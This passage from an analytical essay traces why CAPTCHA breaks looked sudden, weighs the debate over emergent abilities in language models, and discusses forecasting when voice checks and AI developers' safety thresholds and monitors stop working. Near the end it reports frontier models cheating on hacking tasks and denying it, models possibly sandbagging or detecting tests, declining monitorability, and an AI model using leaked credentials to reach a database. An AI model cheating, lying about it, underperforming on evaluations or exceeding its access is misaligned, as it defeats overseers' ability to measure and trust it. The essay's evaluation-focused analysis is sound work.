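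The test sets differed too. According to Parkhi and colleagues, Golle's best result came from testing on 2,000 photos, and with so small a sample, chance alone could move the accuracy between about 81% and 84%, which means a pass rate between 8% and 13%. Parkhi and colleagues trained on pet pictures from elsewhere and tested on 24,990 Asirra photos. Their face detectors scored 94.2% on their own pictures and 92.9% on Asirra's. Adding information about fur raised accuracy on their own pictures to about 95%, but they had too few Asirra photos to train that version for the CAPTCHA. An accuracy of 95% on Asirra would have meant a pass rate of 54%, so the 2012 point in the series depends on which version they could run.

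### Results that stayed private

Announcement lag is the time between a capability existing and the public learning that it breaks a CAPTCHA. The three known lags are seven months for the attack on Microsoft's text test, more than seven months for the Maryland group's attack on reCAPTCHA's audio, and about ten months for Google's discovery that its own network could read reCAPTCHA's words.

On Valentine's Day 2014, two months before announcing that discovery, Google showed visitors undistorted words such as "Love" and "Flowers" and relied on risk analysis (Raphelson, 2014, *No more word puzzles*).

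Criminals have no reason to disclose a break, so the known lags between a break and its disclosure are probably shorter than the typical lag. Golle's conference paper cites a January 2008 report that somebody had hacked Yahoo's CAPTCHA and a February 2008 report that spammers were getting past Google's, and neither came from a researcher explaining a method.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a program or a paid worker solved a CAPTCHA. The Independent wrote that hiring cheap workers was the most efficient way past one. One of the 33 comments under Google's October 2013 post was an ad recruiting people for that work. Another commenter had heard of automated solvers that succeeded much more often than the commenter did. That was hearsay, but a careful reader had little better evidence.

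Secrecy explains delays of months, but the gaps in the table at the start of this section last years. Asirra's break was public from March 2008, though hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Golle's conference version that October added a caution against using Asirra without safeguards, yet site owners could still find Asirra warmly recommended in 2012.

Later papers make the same mistake on a smaller scale when they cite only the latest result. *Seeing Through the Mask* (September 2024) credits Plesner and colleagues with having "recently shown" that machines solve reCAPTCHA as well as people do. Searles and colleagues had already compared people with a published solver in 2023 and found that the solver did slightly better. A reader who first learned of the subject from *Seeing Through the Mask* would date the change at least a year too late.

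### Scores that missed the hard part

The best-known text benchmarks measured recognition of single characters, but attackers struggled mostly with segmentation, or finding each character in the image. Chellapilla and Simard's program passed Google's 2004 CAPTCHA 4.9% of the time. Perfect letter recognition alone would have raised that only to 10.2%, while perfect segmentation alone would have raised it to 48%.

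So a decade of progress on single digits could leave the pass rate almost unchanged, while one advance in segmentation could multiply it by ten. When Goodfellow and colleagues made that advance, the single-digit record barely improved.

PASCAL VOC, by contrast, was misleading because its task was harder than Asirra's. A benchmark can therefore make a CAPTCHA look safer than it is if it leaves out the skill that determines whether an attack succeeds, or if its task is harder than the CAPTCHA's.

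### Real jumps in method

Some of the suddenness was real, and the clearest case is AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures such jumps by how many years they would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points with AlexNet in 2012. The second drop would have taken about four years at the earlier pace, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

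The answer depends on the scale, as it did with Asirra. AlexNet was four years ahead of the trend on the logarithm of the error and six years ahead on the reciprocal of the error. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years and concluded that this was not one. It also noted that the trend rested on only two earlier contests, which left the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

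Asirra's scores are consistent with a real speed-up. After mid-2012 their log-odds rose about five times as fast as in the four years before, and a convolutional network won the Kaggle contest. But the contest also gave many competitors thousands of labelled Asirra photos to train on, which Parkhi and colleagues had not used, so the network cannot explain the whole speed-up.

Measurement and publicity do not fully explain why the breaks looked sudden, because the underlying ability also improved unevenly on Asirra, ImageNet and crowded text. On crowded text, the decisive advance was a network that did not need to separate the letters.

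### The argument over emergent abilities

Language-model researchers have argued about a very similar question since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Wei's team called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores. On a chart, the score stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply.

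Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that sudden jumps in language models' test results often come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a model's chance of getting one digit of a sum right rises smoothly with its size. If the model gets credit only when every digit is right, just as every character of a CAPTCHA must be right, its score is that chance raised to the power of the number of digits. The score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

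Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when scored on exact answers, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many symbols were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance. They also examined the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

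Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made gradual improvement look sudden using MNIST, a digit benchmark from 1998. LeNet networks of increasing size got gradually better at naming one digit. When they gave credit only for naming every digit in a set, the same networks seemed to gain a new ability at a certain size.

Critics replied on several grounds:

- Wei and colleagues had already checked three tasks with scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues answered with simulations in which two of those scores, BLEU and ROUGE, also changed sharply when the error rate changed slightly.
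- Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions. They used smooth measures, such as the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still took off only after the model's average error at predicting text had fallen below a threshold.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation where, in its reading, the jumps survive a change of score.
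- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several smooth measures of a model's output changing abruptly at the same point in training.

By late 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers also see sharp changes in smooth measures and inside models during a single training run. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in how a model works.

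The CAPTCHA record supports the same mixed answer, but the evidence is messier because the solvers that attacked Asirra differed in method, training data and developers. Studies of emergence usually compare models of different sizes from one family.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a test can't detect a success rate much smaller than one divided by the number of questions. In 2011, Bursztein and colleagues tried their Decaptcha program on 1,000 reCAPTCHA challenges, and it solved none. A program with a true pass rate of 0.3% would also score zero about one time in 20. That rate is 30 times the 0.01% limit Chellapilla and Simard had set, so a program that scored 0% could already have been dangerous and close to becoming much better.

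### Why the defender can still call it a jump

A website's defender could accept Schaeffer and colleagues' whole argument and still object that the jump in harm is real, because a program that labels 11 of 12 photos correctly gets no account. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise gave no credit for partly correct house numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to score a model arguably depends on what people want from it.

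This objection seems right to me about harm, but by that measure the jump came earlier than the headlines put it. The designers' 56.9% program would have needed about 870 attempts per success on Asirra, Golle's about 10, Parkhi and colleagues' between two and three, and Sermanet's little more than one. For an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing, the fall from 870 to 10 mattered far more than all later improvements, and it came six years before the Kaggle result.

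An operator therefore needs both numbers. Item accuracy is easier to extrapolate, so it can warn of a break before the pass rate reveals one. The pass rate measures the damage, so the operator needs it to judge how much harm the next few points of accuracy will do.

### Benchmark gains that led to nothing

In hindsight, people notice the benchmarks that improved before a break and forget those that improved when no break followed. A rough count of the new records already described, excluding each benchmark's starting score, gives 17: two on MNIST between 2000 and 2003, three on SVHN's single digits, and four each on ImageNet, Switchboard and COCO.

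Three of the 17 records led within about two years to a published CAPTCHA break that used the record-setting method. They were the MNIST records of 2000 and 2003 and Goodfellow and colleagues' record on house numbers. On a generous count, the 2013 ImageNet contest is a fourth, since Sermanet's network did well there before winning the Asirra contest. Someone who had warned operators after every record would have been wrong at least 13 times.

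That tally is a little unfair to the forecaster, because the eight records on Switchboard and COCO came after programs had already broken the matching CAPTCHAs. Three or four of the other nine led to a break, but a forecaster could not have picked them out by the size of the gain. The three records that led to breaks each beat the previous best by less than a third of a percentage point. The two biggest gains, on Switchboard in 2011 and ImageNet in 2012, did not lead to the first break of any CAPTCHA.

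The count also includes only benchmarks that resemble a CAPTCHA, and that resemblance was easier to judge afterwards. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same problem about emergent abilities. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). With so many combinations, a few will show a dramatic jump by chance.

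One dated public forecast turned out fairly well. On April 17, 2014, a reader commenting on Google's announcement wrote that CAPTCHAs "will be dead in the next 10 years", because computers would be better at solving them than any human. Ten years later, published solvers were about as good as people at reCAPTCHA's photo grids, though millions of websites still used them. The commenter gave no data and no other reasoning, and nobody has counted how many comments guessed a much shorter or longer time, such as two years or fifty.

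## Estimating when other checks on AI will expire

The commenter's ten-year forecast was not based on measurements. The operator of a check that relies on programs lacking some ability could make a better forecast by measuring how quickly programs are gaining it. This method can also be used for checks other than CAPTCHAs. A bank that identifies customers by their voices over the phone assumes that programs cannot copy those voices. A company that releases an AI model because tests found it too weak to do serious harm has to test its successors before one is capable of such harm.

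### A procedure drawn from the CAPTCHA breaks

1. Name the ability as narrowly as the check allows. Asirra relied on programs failing to tell cats from dogs in clear shelter photos. Scores for finding cats in cluttered scenes made that look much harder than it was.
2. Split the ability into component skills and find the one programs are worst at. For crowded text, it was finding the letters.
3. Find a benchmark for that skill or build one from the check itself, and test a program trained on the check as well as general ones. For distorted text, 1,600 training challenges per scheme were enough.
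4. Convert the scores into a failure rate for the whole check. Multiplying them gives a first estimate, which can be wrong by a factor of ten, so the operator should then run complete attempts, with as many retries as an attacker would get.
5. Set a replacement date, with a margin in case progress speeds up.
6. Track cost as well as accuracy. The Halligan solver passed most CAPTCHAs it tried but cost slightly more than paying a person, so spammers had little reason to switch.

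Suppose programs get 60% of items right on the weakest skill, and the check becomes useless when they get 80%. In log-odds, these are 0.41 and 1.39. If the log-odds have been rising by 0.5 a year, the check has about 23 months left, but if the pace doubled tomorrow, it would have about 12. An operator who needs three months to notice the change and six to install a replacement should therefore start in about three months.

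It is reasonable to plan for the rate of AI progress to double, because it has nearly done so before. The research group Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth in the best score on its general capability index accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

### Trying it on a familiar voice

In August 2026, a 67-year-old man in Kolkata took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance and said that a relative was in the hospital. He sent Rs 95,990 within an hour, then found that the acquaintance had never called. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes the case as a warning about AI voice cloning.

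The relevant ability is impersonating a particular person in live conversation well enough to convince a listener or a bank's voice-matching software. An impostor needs a recording of the person, a good copy of the voice, quick replies, and some knowledge of the person's life or account. A bank that matches the voice and asks about recent payments is also relying on the impostor not knowing about those payments.

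The public figures give a rough idea of what failure rate would be dangerous. According to Seth, India recorded 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025 and losses of about Rs 225 billion, or roughly Rs 80,000 per complaint. If a successful call with a cloned voice earns a fraudster the same amount, calls that cost Rs 800 each break even when one in 100 succeeds, and calls that cost Rs 8 each break even when one in 10,000 does. These figures cover every kind of cyber fraud, so the average for voice cloning may be quite different. Still, a bank can't choose a tolerable failure rate without knowing what a call costs the fraudster, and automation lowers that cost.

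The available figures do not measure the accuracy of voice clones. India has no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud, and a count of successful frauds would not give a pass rate without the number of failed attempts. In the largest recent case, fraudsters using AI impersonation took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram (McConvey 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*), but the size of the loss does not show how many attempts it took. Without a series of scores on one test, nobody can calculate when voice checks will expire.

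A bank could produce the missing scores itself by cloning volunteers' voices and calling its own line with the clones every month. If 300 calls all failed, it could be fairly confident that the pass rate was below 1%. It would need about 30,000 calls, all failed, to be as confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

Software that detects cloned voices does not remove the problem, because it relies on clones being imperfect. Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital*, reports a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice checks a year by 2028. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls would flag about 55 million a year.

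Banks are already reconsidering how they establish identity, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026). Seth advises individuals to hang up and call back on a number already saved in their phone. This checks who answers a known number instead of how the caller sounds, so voice cloning alone does not defeat it.

### Thresholds and re-tests at AI developers

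Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and when the companies will test for them, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. One of the tests the Forum suggests resembles running complete attempts on a CAPTCHA. Novices carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the two sets of success rates.

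The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8 sets thresholds, such as a model giving significant help with biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It also covers the risk that a widely trusted model might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic allows the first safety argument against sabotage to be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to need other evidence, including code review, monitoring and signs that the model is not inclined to deceive. It has not set a date for when capability limitations will stop being enough.

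Re-test dates have been hard to keep. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is sensible, but six months is long compared with how quickly models gain some abilities. OpenAI's models, for example, became good at icon-clicking CAPTCHAs in about seven months, though easier test conditions may have helped.

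Anthropic's earlier policy also called for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold scale-up. In the same 2024 update, the company acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this carried little risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes the problem more generally. Companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk is below some limit, and a test that the model passes easily cannot show that. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody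 has solved yet.

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the policy. In the first version, from 2023, it had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

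*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's bad behavior are declining, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Borrowing a date from general trends

An operator that has no past scores for its own check might use a general trend instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The log-odds of a model's score equal α(C − D), so a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

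If C rises steadily, the log-odds of the best score on each benchmark also rise steadily, at a rate that depends on the benchmark's slope. That would justify drawing a straight line through the log-odds. With a slope of 1, the best score would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 50%, and with a slope of 4, less than eight months. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far. A date calculated this way for a new check would therefore tend to be too late.

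The trend can also change. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year after it, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from GPT-4o would have expected a model as strong as GPT-5 in November 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 15 months earlier.

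In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the pace of AI progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no speed-up. Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is a doubling of that pace that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. The 2024 speed-up was 1.95-fold and probably had another cause, so a developer would have to show what caused a speed-up as well as how large it was.

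In the same paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. This helps to explain why a sixfold margin is hard to rely on. If the margin counts efficiency gains, better algorithms alone would use it up in about a year at the central estimate and in five and a half months at the fastest.

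A single score for overall capability also doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that uses images. GPT-5.4's weak result on CaptchaArena is another example.

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict its score on a particular benchmark. It makes separate forecasts for models with ordinary tools and prompts and for models with carefully optimized ones. A check's operator should use the higher forecast, because attackers will optimize their tools and prompts.

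### What pretraining loss can forecast

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). He wants them to agree on limits that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better.

Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear once the logarithm of perplexity, a form of this loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But he wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). So we can use the measure to predict that some checks are about to fail, but not which ones.

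The timing is also uncertain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. At the old pace, models would take about 11 months to cross the range Pachocki named, and at the new pace about seven weeks.

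Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Loss does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage when it practices tasks and receives feedback. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

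Kaplan's other objections are that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry more risk of unintended behavior. He proposes that developers also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking evasion is closest to the procedure for CAPTCHAs, because it measures the particular skill that would defeat a monitor.

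### Where the comparison with CAPTCHAs fails

A broken CAPTCHA mostly lets in some spam accounts, and a researcher can detect the break by running a few hundred challenges. A safety check on AI can fail without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked. Some failures are also too serious to measure by letting them happen repeatedly, so developers have to estimate the risk from component skills, which was the least reliable method for CAPTCHAs.

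Anyone attacking a CAPTCHA wants to succeed, so published pass rates at least reflect real attempts. But a model in a safety test may do worse than it can, sometimes because of how the testers run it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The model may also recognize the test, and Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that future systems may be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Repeating a test does not correct for a model that underperforms every time.

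Public scores also cover only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, in charts Kaplan published. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), one internal model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Scores on that index rose from GPT-4o's 127 to Fable 5.2's 179.4 in about two and a half years, or 21 points a year. At that rate, the internal model was roughly four months ahead.

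Outside evaluators do not fully close this gap. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its conclusions, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed figures that companies could publish regularly, including the share of AI research that AI performs.

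Secrecy is less of a problem for developers, who can test their strongest models before anyone else has them, as Google did with the network that learned to read reCAPTCHA.

### Checks that ask for a credential

Some researchers would rather use checks that don't rely on AI's limitations. A website that asks for proof of identity does not become less secure when programs get better at recognizing images. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for people to prove to websites that they are human without revealing who they are. A trusted institution, such as a government office, would confirm that each applicant is a real person and issue them only one digital credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they have a credential without giving their name, and websites could not use it to track them from one site to another.

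The main advantage of a credential over a CAPTCHA is that each person can get only one. A spammer who can solve one CAPTCHA can solve thousands, but renting a credential provides only one person's worth of accounts.

Credentials still depend on AI being unable to forge the cryptography or impersonate a person when the institution issues the credential. Issuing credentials over a video call would tacitly rely on programs being bad at imitation, as a bank's voice recognition does. In-person checks would hold up better. Designers can strengthen cryptography by using longer keys, provided that nobody finds a flaw in the method itself. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has come with advances in mathematics and cybersecurity, so the assumption that nobody will find such a flaw also needs watching.

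A credential also shows only that a person once obtained it, and a thief, a renter or a program may be using it now. In the PyPI incident, Anthropic's model got into a company's database with leaked credentials and didn't have to imitate anyone.

Other objections to credentials are unrelated to AI. People without documents could lose access to services, and issuers could refuse credentials to people they dislike. Adler and colleagues discuss both as problems that a system would have to solve.

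Credentials also cannot replace checks on what a model can do. A credential could help a bank decide whether to trust a caller, but a developer still has to test a model to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon.
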